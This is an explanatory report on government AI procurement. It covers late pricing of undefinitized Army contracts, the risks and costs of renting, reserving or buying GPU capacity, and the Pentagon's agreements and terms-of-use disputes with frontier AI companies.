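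Negotiations can use up the rest of the period. When the Army made an offer in November 2023 for part of a Patriot missile order, the company took 98 days to respond. Army staff also complained that sellers could raise their prices between submitting a proposal and agreeing to terms, which restarted the process.

### When the 180 days begin

Army officers disagreed about when the time limit for reaching a final price started. By law, it starts on the day the seller submits a qualifying proposal. Some officers used that date, but others waited until the audit agencies had accepted the proposal for review or had finished reviewing it. The policy staff at the Army Contracting Command told one officer that a proposal doesn't qualify until someone has evaluated it, and the command had no written policy on the question.

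The choice of start date moved the deadline by 90 days for the Army's order of 1,300 Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. The Army signed the order on May 25, 2022, with a ceiling of $624.6 million. The company submitted its proposal on November 17, almost two weeks early, and the Army's milestone sheet recorded this as the date of the qualifying proposal. The contracting officer nevertheless started the 180 days on February 15, 2023, when the audit agency finished its review, which moved the deadline from mid-May to mid-August.

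The late start doesn't explain most of the delay. The two sides agreed terms 484 days after the company submitted its proposal and 394 days after the start date the Army preferred, so the order was late by either count. The auditors list the order among the three contracts with waivers. A wrong start date does more harm on a contract without a waiver, because the officer may not realise that the deadline is close.

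The officers' view makes some practical sense, since nobody can be sure a proposal is complete before reading it. But if the clock starts only when the audit ends, a slow audit never counts against the buyer. An agency buying a model test could avoid this dispute by agreeing in the contract on what the proposal must contain and how many days the agency has to reject an incomplete one.

### Why buyers rarely put pressure on sellers

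Officials told the DoD Inspector General in 2020 that "nothing happens" when a proposal is late. Buyers had awarded 105 of the 116 actions in that audit without competition, and contracting officers said that often no other company could do the work. The rules at the time let officers reduce only progress payments, a type of financing used on fixed-price contracts. In May 2023, following the auditors' recommendations, the department adopted the 5% rule, which covers all requests for financing and requires officers to explain in writing why they did or did not withhold money.

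The change had no visible effect on the Army contracts in the 2025 audit. Officers withheld nothing on any of the 12 contracts with late proposals. Seven of those proposals came in after the new rule took effect, and none of their files contained the required explanation. Some staff didn't know about the requirement, and others called the omission an oversight.

The officers gave the Department of Defense Inspector General several reasons for not withholding payment:

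- They couldn't point to a substantial risk that would justify it.
- On at least five contracts, they thought that waiting for the proposal was in the government's best interest.
- Some of the delays were beyond the company's control, for example because the Army had changed its order.

The argument about risk was reasonable in at least one case. The proposal for a $14.6 million contract for technical help with Patriot missiles was 97 days late. The Army had committed about $4 million, or about 28% of the ceiling, but the company had spent only about $40,000, so withholding 5% of its bill would have saved $2,000. However, staff also said that many companies were typically late without justification, and tolerating this on small contracts teaches them to expect the same on large ones.

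Officers were just as reluctant to set the price themselves, because they feared damaging relations with suppliers and having to pay later claims from current budgets. The auditors considered 11 of the late contracts eligible for this, but the Army tried it on only one. In that case, the officer failed to give the company the required written approval 30 days beforehand, which exposed the Army to a dispute. When the officer on the air-defence order warned the company that the Army would set the price, the company quickly supplied documents it had been slow to provide, but the contract still had no final price 472 days after the proposal.

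Meetings had more success. Officials at the Army's Redstone Arsenal, which signed 14 of the 18 contracts, met companies and auditors to discuss overdue agreements. The meeting led to the settlement of three contracts in the sample, and the officials planned to hold three such meetings a year. An AI testing centre with only a few suppliers could do the same cheaply.

The Army Contracting Command accepted all 14 of the auditors' recommendations and promised to act on them by September 30, 2025. The recommendations include realistic due dates for proposals, a single rule for when the clock starts, and training on when to withhold payment or set a price. An undated DoD Inspector General web page lists the recommendation on withholding payment as open. Agreed changes have sometimes been slow. After auditors suggested in 2012 that the department's profit form show costs already incurred separately,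 the department changed the rule in 2018 and the form in 2020. An Army officer was still using the old form for contracts signed in 2022 and 2023.

### Whether lateness costs money

The most direct evidence comes from reconstruction contracts in Iraq. In a 2006 review, summarised in its 2007 report, GAO examined how contracting officials responded when the Defense Contract Audit Agency questioned some of a company's costs. Officials were more likely to follow the auditors' advice when they negotiated before the company had spent much, and less likely to remove a questioned cost from the price once the company had paid it.

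An officer can strike out a forecast cost more easily than refuse to repay money the company has already spent, because refusing causes the company an immediate loss, which it may dispute. In the model test, the officer could have questioned the $2 million of idle processor time more easily in a forecast than after the laboratory had paid for it. The Iraq finding doesn't show how much the government lost, because auditors sometimes question costs that turn out to be justified.

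Officers can also pay too much profit if they ignore the seller's lower risk on costs already repaid. GAO found that only 14 of 77 negotiation records discussed this lower risk, and that officers generally applied one profit rate to the whole contract. The DoD Inspector General's 2012 summary found that officers kept inadequate records on 108 of 251 contracts and didn't account for the lower risk on another ten. In the 2025 audit, officers had settled 13 of the 18 contracts. They made no adjustment on three of these, all handled by the officer who used the old form, and the records for seven didn't adequately explain the decision.

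Only the DoD Inspector General's 2020 audit estimated the overpayment. On 12 actions worth $523.9 million, the department may have paid $4.6 million too much profit, or about 0.9% of their value. The largest example was a rocket disposal contract on which the Army paid out all the first year's money before it agreed on a price. The officer then allowed the maximum 6% for cost risk for that year and the next four, which may have added $1.1 million. Another officer made the opposite mistake and may have underpaid a company by up to $670,000.

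If the same 0.9% applied to the $40 million model test, the overpayment would be about $350,000. The auditors chose to calculate only one part of the profit and didn't estimate whether the underlying costs were too high. If a laboratory spent 5% more than necessary because nobody was watching its costs, that would add about $2 million, so the excess costs could easily be larger than the overpayment the auditors measured.

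On 15 contracts in the 2012 summary, officers lacked adequate evidence that the price was reasonable because the work had finished before the two sides agreed on it. Short projects are most at risk of this. The late contracts in that sample averaged 363 days from signing to agreement, three months longer than the entire nine-month model test.

None of these audits compared late contracts with similar ones settled on time, so they can't show how much an earlier agreement would have saved. Officers might take longer to settle contracts for work that was always going to cost more, such as a new weapon with changing specifications. GAO found no clear relationship between a contract's value or final type and the time taken to settle it, but it didn't measure how difficult the work was.

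The provisional ceiling isn't a reliable benchmark either. GAO's list of contracts includes a hangar floor repair that the Air Force priced in 22 days at $1.43 million, almost exactly its ceiling. It also includes periscope parts for armoured vehicles, which had no final price for 16 months. The Army then settled on about $1.6 million, far below the $2.5 million ceiling. The delay may have given the Army better cost information, or the ceiling may have been too high, or the order may have shrunk. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they show that an auditor can't assume a late price is always a high one.

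A better test would take contracts of similar difficulty, some priced late and some on time, and compare each one's final cost with an independent estimate made before work began. An agency that buys many AI evaluations could easily collect these figures if it required an estimate before starting any urgent work.

On this evidence, the case for settling the final price on time rests on incentives and on the buyer's weaker position when negotiating over money already spent. The size of the saving is unknown, which is a reason to take quick, cheap steps, such as requesting the audit on the first day, and a reason not to stop useful work just to meet a deadline.

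### Warning signs in an open contract

A buyer or auditor can look for the following signs while a contract still has no final price. No single sign proves that money is being wasted, and a good contract file should include an explanation for any that appear. The legal thresholds apply to American defence contracts, but a private company that has let a laboratory start work without a price could look for the same signs.

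- **The urgency is doubtful.** GAO thought better planning might have avoided 10 of its 77 undefinitized contracts. The intelligence agency signed one for continuing services the day after the old contract ended. It also used an urgent order for images of hurricane damage to set up a permanent facility that it had been planning for some time. An emergency model test that grows to include a long-planned laboratory would deserve the same suspicion.
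- **The proposal is due sooner than this supplier has ever managed.** The buyer should compare the date with the supplier's past proposals and ask whether the same people are also doing the tests.
- **The work has changed but the schedule hasn't.** Each new model version or type of test should come with a decision about the due date and the ceiling.
- **The buyer committed half the ceiling on the first day.** The first payment should match what the supplier expects to spend before agreement.
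- **The proposal is overdue and the file says nothing about it.** The officer should have recorded a reason for withholding payment or not doing so.
- **The file gives two different start dates for the 180 days.** The safe choice is the day the supplier submitted the proposal. An auditor should also find the date when obligations will pass 50% of the ceiling, since that deadline may come first.
- **Nobody has requested an audit within a few days of the proposal.** The buyer should have read the supplier's checklist and warned the audit agency in advance.
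- **One side has left an offer unanswered for a month.** At that rate, six exchanges would use up the whole period.
- **Nobody can say how much of the work is complete.** Officers told GAO that they couldn't apply the 40% limit on letter contracts because they had no agreed baseline. For a model test, the buyer could set one at the start, for example by counting completed tasks and runs.
- **The contract has a new officer or is missing from the tracking list.** Someone should compare the list with the actual files every month.
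- **The draft price applies one profit rate to everything.** The record should show how much the supplier had spent when it submitted its proposal, and how that affected the rate.

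## Buying computing capacity

Buyers of processor time usually have a price to start from, because providers publish hourly rates and can quote for larger quantities. American agencies normally pay a fixed rate, since rented capacity is a commercial service and they can't reimburse a seller's costs for those. Buyers must still decide how many hours to commit to and for how long, which determines who loses money when rental prices move, processors sit idle, capacity arrives late or a better chip comes out.

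Most published prices are for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, and especially for two Nvidia models, the H100 and the newer B200. Providers usually quote a price per GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour.

### Six ways to get the same processors

The table shows who usually bears each risk, although a contract can move any of them.

| Arrangement | Change in rental prices | Idle processors | Late delivery | Obsolete chips |
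|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rental | Buyer | Provider | Buyer, who may find nothing available | Provider |
| One-year reservation | Buyer if prices fall, provider if they rise | Buyer | Provider loses revenue, buyer loses time | Mostly provider |
| Multi-year take-or-pay | As above, for longer | Buyer | As above | Buyer until the contract ends |
| Prepayment | As in the underlying contract | Buyer | Buyer, whose money the provider already holds | As in the underlying contract |
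| Buying the machines | Buyer | Buyer | Buyer, unless the seller owes a penalty | Buyer |
| Public-private partnership | Depends on the agreement | Usually shared | Usually shared | Usually shared |

Hourly rental is the smallest commitment for a buyer, as long as the buyer deletes the machine when finished. Akamai's Korean-language price list, *클라우드 GPU 요금*, gives a price of $24 an hour for a machine with eight of Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 chips. It also states that charges continue on a machine that is switched off until the customer deletes it, so a testing team that shut one down for 60 hours over a weekend would still owe $1,440. Some providers bill by the second, but *Agora* (2025), a survey of ten providers, found this mainly in flexible, self-service products. A buyer negotiating for a large block of capacity will probably still pay by the hour or month.

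Hourly capacity may also be unavailable when the buyer needs it. In August 2026, CoreWeave, an American company that rents Nvidia processors to AI developers, described its near-term capacity as "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). A reservation solves this by setting aside a fixed quantity for a fixed period, usually at a lower rate. A take-or-pay contract does the same for several years and obliges the customer to pay whether or not it uses the capacity.

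Some customers also pay early. CoreWeave (2026) expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months of its third-quarter results. A customer that borrows at 8% to pay for a year in advance instead of monthly spends about 3.7% of the price on interest, so it should want a bigger discount than that. The customer also takes on the provider's financial risk. CoreWeave lost $709 million in that quarter, and International Business Times Australia's *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) reported that it carries about $46.9 billion in debt.

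Buying the machines replaces rent with a large initial payment. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) used a vendor's quote of $600,000 for a system with eight B200s, or $75,000 per chip including the surrounding equipment. At the early October 2026 rental price of $5.86 an hour, the rent on one chip would reach that amount after about 12,800 hours, or 17.5 months of continuous use. Paying for power, space and staff would lengthen that period, and using the machine half the time would double it. Chip makers release a new generation every 18 to 24 months, according to *AI Token Futures Market* (2026), so an owner might barely recover the purchase price before a better chip comes out. The old machine would still have some value, and older machines have recently had high value.

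### What large customers have promised to pay

CoreWeave publishes more about its long-term contracts than most providers because it is a listed company that borrows against them. It reported a revenue backlog of $132.5 billion on September 30, 2026, up from $55.6 billion a year earlier. The backlog counts what customers have committed to pay, plus other amounts CoreWeave expects from those contracts. All of it depends on CoreWeave delivering the capacity and keeping it available.

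Much of that capacity can't yet be running. The backlog equals about nine years of revenue at the quarter's rate of $3.66 billion, while CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* puts the average contract length at about five years, up from four a year earlier. Its committed contracts generally start either on a fixed date or when CoreWeave delivers the capacity. Starting on delivery is better for the customer, because a late data centre could otherwise use up part of the period the customer is paying for.

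CoreWeave was late in delivering computing capacity to a customer in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the customer accepted a new schedule and a later end date, which postponed CoreWeave's revenue but preserved the contract's full value. The customer got the hours it had ordered, but later, on chips that were closer to being out of date.

The largest commitments come from a few companies. CoreWeave (2025) put OpenAI's total commitment at up to about $22.4 billion and a new agreement with Meta at up to about $14.2 billion. Both figures are maximums, so the customers may pay less. CoreWeave warns in its annual report (quoted in *Wiki/Primary documents*) that relying on a small number of customers increases the risk that one of them won't pay. In November 2025, Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia announced that Anthropic would buy $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud.

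A chip supplier can also carry the risk of unsold capacity. Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion* describes a $6.3 billion take-or-pay order under which Nvidia must pay, until April 2032, for capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell to others. Nvidia sells CoreWeave its chips, so it has an interest in CoreWeave being able to buy more.

None of these disclosures describes a price set at the provider's costs plus a margin. Constellation Research's *CoreWeave Q2 stronger than expected, touts backlog* reports that CoreWeave passes increases in component costs on to customers, which has some of the same effect. But under a true cost-plus contract, the customer would also benefit when costs fell and would have a right to see the provider's accounts. The contracts are mostly private, so outsiders can't rule out a cost-plus clause.

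### Rental prices from 2024 to 2026

The rent for an H100 chip reached $8 an hour in early 2024, when chips were scarcest, and fell below $2 in late 2025, according to Al Bayan's report *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية*. A customer that signed a two-year contract at the peak price would have been paying more than four times the market rate by late 2025. By early October 2026, the data company Silicon Data put the H100 at $2.77 an hour and the B200 at $5.86.

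Rents for newer chips rose much faster in 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports Ornn Data figures cited by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Since January, rents had risen 160% for the H200 (an improved H100), 120% for the B200 and 35% for the H100. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Every model the firm tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if the chips had lost value evenly over six years. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, or 37.5% in all.

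Longer commitments don't always earn much of a discount. In October 2026, Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates* reported a Chinese provider's five-year quote of 84,000 yuan per unit per month, about 14.58 yuan per GPU-hour. A one-year lease elsewhere in China was quoted at 87,000 yuan. The five-year customer would save 3.4% but take on four more years of price risk on the H100, which is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest chip. The five-year deal had not closed.

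### Hourly rental against a one-year reservation

Suppose an agency wants 100 H100s for testing models. It can rent them at $3.50 an hour each or reserve them for a year at $2.80 an hour each. *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives similar mid-October prices of $3.53 for advertised hourly rates and $2.74 for completed rentals.

The year has 8,760 hours, so the reservation covers 876,000 GPU-hours and costs about $2.45 million however many of them the agency uses. The two options cost the same when

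share of hours used × 3.50 = 2.80, so share = 2.80 ÷ 3.50 = 80%

If the agency uses more than 80% of the hours, the reservation is cheaper. At 60%, paying by the hour would cost $1.84 million, about $0.61 million less than the reservation.

Suppose hourly prices move by 30% just after the agency signs and stay there for the year. The table assumes the agency uses 90% of the hours.

| Hourly rate | Use needed for the reservation to pay | Cost by the hour | Cost of reservation | Effect of reserving |
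|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3.50 (no change) | 80% | $2.76m | $2.45m | Saves $0.31m |
| $2.45 (30% fall) | 114%, so never | $1.93m | $2.45m | Costs $0.52m more |
| $4.55 (30% rise) | 62% | $3.59m | $2.45m | Saves $1.13m |

After the fall, the reservation loses money even if the agency uses every hour. At 90% use, an 11% fall in the hourly rate, to $3.11, would wipe out the saving. If prices moved halfway through the year instead, the agency would need to use 94% of the hours to break even after the fall and 70% after the rise.

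Evaluation teams that work in bursts are unlikely to use their processors 80% of the time. An agency that tested six models a year for 30 days each would need its processors for 180 days, or 49% of the time, and the reservation wouldn't save money even after a 30% rise. The agency may still want a reservation, because a 30-day review leaves no time to wait for capacity.

Combining reserved and hourly chips often works better. Suppose the agency needs 40 of the chips all year, for developing tests and repeating old ones, and the other 60 only during the 180 days of reviews. Reserving 40 and renting 60 by the hour would cost about $1.89 million, compared with $2.13 million for renting everything by the hour and $2.45 million for reserving everything. With the combination, the agency would depend on finding 60 chips at short notice, so it might pay a provider a little extra to guarantee them.

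### Tying the rate to a published price

Buyers and sellers can avoid having to predict market prices by letting the rate change with them. The *FAR Overhaul* calls this a fixed-price contract with economic price adjustment, and agencies may use it for commercial services. The price goes up or down when events named in the contract occur. The contracting officer must find that the adjustment is necessary to protect both sides from large swings in labour or material costs, or to allow for changes in the seller's established prices. The officer must also make sure the starting price doesn't already include an allowance for the same risk.

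Under Part 16, price adjustments can be based on the seller's published prices, its actual labour and material costs, or an index of such costs, but each has a drawback for AI compute.

The seller controls its own published prices. If an agency had tied its rate to CoreWeave's prices in June 2026, the rate could have risen by 37.5% within a few months. To limit this risk, the regulation normally restricts such adjustments to industry-wide changes. The standard clauses also cap total increases at 10% unless the head of the contracting office approves more. The agency might need its own clause, because the standard ones cover supplies and rented capacity is a service.

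Adjusting the price for the seller's actual costs would miss most of what a compute provider spends. CoreWeave spends mainly at the start, when it buys chips and equips data centres, and those costs are fixed by the time a customer is using the machines. Electricity is the obvious cost that could still change. The regulation also excludes profit and most overheads from these adjustments, so the provider couldn't earn a margin on a higher electricity bill.

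An index seems the most natural choice, but the regulation allows one only for contracts with substantial costs more than a year after work begins. That would exclude the one-year reservation and might allow a three-year one. The regulation also refers to indexes of labour and material costs, whereas a rental index measures the market price of a service. An agency would have to decide whether a rental index is an acceptable substitute and approve the clause under its own procedures.

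Suppose it did so for a three-year reservation at the same $2.80, with a 10% cap on increases. The rate would be

rate = 2.80 × (index now ÷ index at signing), up to 3.08

If the market price fell 30%, the agency would pay $1.96 and the reservation would again be worthwhile above 80% use. If the market price rose 30%, the agency would pay $3.08 and the reservation would be worthwhile above 68% use. The provider would absorb all of any fall but gain only a small part of a large rise, so it would probably ask for a higher starting rate or a minimum price.

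Renegotiating prices each year would be simpler. Part 16 describes a contract type that works this way, with a firm price for the first period and new prices for later ones, but the regulation doesn't list it among the types for commercial services. An agency could get much the same result by signing one-year contracts and holding a new competition each time, though it might then have to move its tests to another provider.

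### Whether the indexes are good enough

The two mid-October figures for the H100 differ by 29%. EconoTimes warns against comparing them directly, since one comes from completed rentals by specialised providers and the other from 36 advertised rates. If a contract uses the same measure throughout, the difference matters only if advertised and actual prices move at different speeds or in different directions, because the formula depends on changes in the index and not on its level.

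Missing data can also distort an index. In *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations*, Wong (2026) deleted some of the data from 190 days of asking prices on one online marketplace and recalculated the daily benchmark. When whole days were deleted, the benchmark was missing on 23% of days but correct on the rest. When the deletions fell mainly on the cheaper groups of machines, the benchmark was available on 86% of days but wrong by about 8% on average. A buyer would notice a missing price but probably not an 8% error, which would come to about $16,000 on the agency's monthly bill of about $204,000. Carrying forward each group's last known price for up to a week cut the error to less than 1%. Wong studied only asking prices, and three of the five chips were consumer models, so indexes of large private deals may behave differently.

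The American futures regulator's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (CFTC, 2026) gives the preliminary view that buyers and sellers set most compute prices in private deals that outsiders can't see. It adds that prices vary widely with the provider, region and contract structure. It also asks how to stop a provider from moving an index by changing its advertised rates or choosing where to sell its capacity. An agency with an index-linked contract should ask the same question, especially if its supplier is large enough to affect the index.

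Whether the index matches the buyer's own capacity also matters. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that a hedge can fail when the two don't match. B200 rents rose much more than H100 rents in 2026, so an agency renting B200s under an H100 index would have paid far less than the market rate, and its supplier would have wanted to get out of the contract.

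These indexes seem good enough to trigger a renegotiation or to adjust a price within narrow limits, but not to set the whole bill for a multi-year contract without human review. A well-drafted clause would name the exact index and chip, use a monthly average, and state what happens if the publisher misses a day, changes its method or drops the chip.

Financial markets may improve the indexes, because traders have a reason to check them. The exchange operator CME planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents from October 5, 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*). Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip running for a month (*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, 2026), and pays out in cash. But Campbell reported that CME wouldn't have regulatory approval in time (*Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The regulator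 had received more than 100 responses to its questions by late October (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*).

Futures trading began sooner in Europe. On December 3, 2026, Compute Desk (2026), which publishes rental indexes, announced that futures based on four of its indexes were trading on a venue regulated in Cyprus. It builds the indexes from private deals for large blocks of reserved capacity, whose prices are closer than advertised rates to what a big customer pays. The company says these deals are verified, but it profits if people trust the indexes, and the futures are only days old.

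A testing laboratory could use such a contract to protect itself against price rises without reserving capacity. Suppose it plans to rent 100 H100s by the hour for a month and buys 100 futures at $2.74. If the index and the laboratory's rental rate of $3.50 an hour both rise 30%, the futures pay it about $60,000 and its rental bill goes up by about $77,000. The hedge covers most of the increase, but not all, because the laboratory's rate is higher than the index. It does not guarantee that the processors will be available.

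Attempts to trade internet bandwidth in 1999 failed partly because sellers' reliability and quality varied too much for anyone to agree on a standard. The market collapsed along with its main backer, Enron. Al Bayan compares bandwidth to compute, whose standard unit also changes every time Nvidia releases a chip.

### How governments buy capacity

The Pentagon mostly avoids promising to buy a set amount of computing capacity. Its main cloud agreement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, dates from December 2022. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle compete for individual orders under a shared ceiling of $9 billion. Unlike CoreWeave's backlog, that ceiling is not a promise to pay. The companies bear most of the risk of low demand, while the department risks losing the newest chips to customers who committed earlier.

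Multi-year take-or-pay contracts are also difficult for US federal agencies because they generally can't promise money that Congress hasn't yet provided, and many of their budgets last only a year. An agency can sign a one-year reservation with later years as options, but the provider can't borrow against an option as it can against a firm commitment, so it will probably charge more.

Specialised providers are entering this market too. CoreWeave reported in its third-quarter results that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had selected it and Parallel Works to run a managed AI cloud for biological research. The company didn't publish the price or the type of contract.

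The Energy Department has used partnerships to get machines it might not have been able to buy outright. In October 2025, it announced new supercomputers at Argonne National Laboratory with Nvidia and Oracle, and at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. Officials said that under the AMD arrangement, the department hosts the machines, the companies supply them and much of the capital, and both sides share the computing power. The government therefore gets its share partly in exchange for space and electricity, so there is no hourly rate to compare with the market. The companies bear more of the risk that the chips become obsolete than they would in a sale. The government has to make sure that the agreement protects its share of computing time when commercial demand is high, because that is when it would have the most trouble renting elsewhere.

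Britain has chosen to own much of its public research computing capacity. The government funds the AI Research Resource, which includes the £225 million Isambard-AI machine at the University of Bristol. Researchers apply for time on it and do not pay by the hour. Taxpayers bear the cost of idle hours and ageing chips, though a shared national machine should be idle less often than one belonging to a single team.

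Pooling could also help an agency that only rents. *TokenBank* (2026) describes an economic model in which a broker buys discounted long-term reservations, resells them in shorter pieces, and pays for any time its customers leave unused. A central purchasing office could buy and divide reservations in this way for several testing teams. If two teams each needed 100 processors for half the year at different times, one reservation could serve both with little unused time. The saving would disappear if a major model release meant the teams all needed the processors in the same month.

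The published terms for these purchases show no sign of an undefinitized contract for computing capacity. An agency could seldom justify one, because it can rent processors at a listed rate on the day it needs them. The strongest case would be a secure cluster that a provider had to build specially, where neither side knew the construction cost. An undefinitized contract is more likely to cover processor time indirectly, when a laboratory starts an urgent evaluation before agreeing a price and bills the agency for the machines it rents.

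## Buying frontier models and custom work from AI companies

Several providers rent out the same chip, so a buyer of processor time can compare their rates. Only one company develops each frontier model, and it spends much of its money on research and training before the model has any customers. No customer can work out what share of that spending it should pay. Governments have therefore had to settle prices with AI companies without knowing much about their costs.

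### The Pentagon's $200 million agreements

In June and July 2025, the Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. CDAO (2025) announced a $200 million ceiling for each company. The companies were to develop "agentic" systems for military, intelligence and office use. In these systems, a model carries out several steps of a job by itself. All four deals are other transaction agreements for prototypes, which most procurement rules don't cover.

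The official notice for OpenAI, reproduced in HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, describes a "fixed amount" agreement worth $200 million. The department obligated $1,999,998 at signing, or 1% of that value. It obligated the same sum for Anthropic, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590014*, and for Google, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025). The fourth agreement is with AIQ Phase, apparently xAI's contracting arm, and HigherGov's *HQ08832590015* also lists its initial value as $1,999,998. Four companies are unlikely to have estimated the same cost to the dollar, so the office probably divided up a budget rather than pricing particular projects.

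The department can spend up to $200 million through each agreement, and a high ceiling lets officials add projects later without starting a new purchase. The department had legally committed only $8 million of the combined $800 million.

Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (June 2025) contrasted OpenAI's deal with large Pentagon technology contracts that have huge advertised totals but guarantee only a small part of them. OpenAI's agreement has since looked much like those contracts. By the end of March 2026, more than nine months into the work, the Pentagon had extended it by a year and added one dollar to its recorded value.

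*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of heavily redacted contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The four companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes as broad as improving "military advantage" across all the armed forces. In February 2026, OpenAI and the Pentagon signed an amendment that expanded the original work, according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

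OpenAI may have done the extra work at its own expense, the department may have paid through other contracts, or the database may be incomplete. OpenAI certainly has other military income. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with US Cyber Command* reports that a training contract has paid the company about $3.5 million, compared with the $2 million obligated under the prototype agreement. GAO reports that poor data have limited what the department itself knows about its use of other transaction agreements, so outsiders shouldn't assume any single record is complete.

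The notices don't list what each company must deliver to be paid. DARPA's *SBIR Sample OT for Prototypes* (2023), a model agreement for small businesses, ties each fixed payment to a milestone the company has completed.

### Agreements for classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the War Department announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks. Three of them already had prototype agreements: OpenAI, Google and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. The others were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Oracle, the chip maker Nvidia, and a newer AI company called Reflection. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* permits "lawful operational use" and gives no prices. The companies "will provide resources" to deploy their systems, but the document doesn't specify who pays for the engineers and secure machines. The Pentagon didn't immediately answer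 when Noury (2026) asked about the financial terms for *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*.

Some of these agreements may be closer to statements of intent than orders for work. A spokeswoman for Reflection, which had not yet released a model, called its deal a "shared understanding" and a first step, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. Amazon and Microsoft already worked in classified settings, and WTOP's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* (2026) found it unclear whether the agreements changed much for them. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the department for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether their terms were identical. Warren (2026) complained that the department had told Congress almost nothing about them beyond the "lawful operational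 use" standard.

The Pentagon also reportedly raised the ceiling on its agreement with Scale AI, the company behind the DualChem questions, to $500 million in May 2026. OpenAI's experience suggests that a higher ceiling is weak evidence of how much the Pentagon will spend.

### How far this resembles starting work without a price

Like an undefinitized contract, an agreement for $200 million of loosely defined prototypes lets a buyer sign before it knows exactly what it wants. Both also put one company in a strong position to win the next piece of work, because its engineers already know the department's data and networks.

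Prototype agreements and undefinitized contracts are much less alike once the company starts spending. Suppose the department wants a model that sorts aircraft maintenance records and offers $5 million in fixed milestone payments under a prototype agreement. If the job costs the company $8 million, the company loses $3 million. Under an undefinitized contract, the department would have repaid the company's allowable costs while they negotiated, and most of the extra $3 million would probably have ended up in the final price.

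The ceilings also work differently. On an undefinitized contract with a $200 million ceiling, the Defense Department could obligate up to $100 million before it received a detailed proposal. Under the prototype agreements, it committed $2 million to each company. Neither side owes the other anything on the remaining $198 million, so they don't have to settle terms for it within 180 days, and the department can decline to order more.

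The department also had similar agreements with four companies, so it could ask all of them to quote for the maintenance project. Most of the undefinitized contracts that auditors examined had gone to a single supplier without competition.

A fixed payment protects the buyer only if the milestone tests whether the system works. A company that is losing money on the maintenance project might hand over a demonstration that works on 50 tidy records and fails on the other 50,000. The department would have to pay for it if the milestone were "deliver a prototype", but not if the milestone required the system to sort 95% of a hidden sample correctly.

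The fixed price may also be a poor guide to the company's costs. Breaking Defense put OpenAI's claimed revenue in 2025 at $10 billion a year, so $2 million was about 0.02% of it. A company of that size can afford to spend far more on a prototype than it receives, in the hope of winning production work. The department benefits during the prototype stage, but officials can learn very little from the price about what production should cost.

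The main danger is that the two sides end up in the arrangement they seemed to have avoided. If the company starts a new project on an official's informal encouragement, it pays for the work itself until someone agrees to fund it. By then the department may depend on the result, and the company can ask for a price based on what it has already spent. Officials can prevent this by agreeing on milestones and payments for each new project before work begins.

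### Terms of use

Buyers and sellers can leave permitted uses unsettled, as well as price and scope. Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic's contract had no clause permitting every lawful use, that such clauses are unusual in defence contracts, and that the Pentagon later asked for one.

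The Pentagon wanted to use any model it bought for whatever its leaders considered lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). When they couldn't agree, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and told its staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that relying on any one company was irresponsible and that Anthropic hadn't wanted to work with the department in the way the department wanted (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

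Anthropic sued in San Francisco and in Washington, D.C., with mixed results. In April 2026, an appeals court refused to lift the supply-chain label, according to a New York Times report that Warren cited in July. Vincent reported that in late August a federal district judge ruled that the designation and the Pentagon's other actions against the company were "illegal and baseless".

OpenAI and the Pentagon also kept negotiating after they had apparently finished. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in early March that they had agreed to add protections against domestic surveillance to their recently settled contract, but had not yet signed the new wording.

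OpenAI and the Pentagon later disputed The Intercept's account of an earlier amendment. One document the news site obtained included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI called it a draft whose wording it had rejected, and the Pentagon also denied agreeing to it. A clause like that would affect the price as well as the permitted uses, because the company might have to train a special version of the model and test it again.

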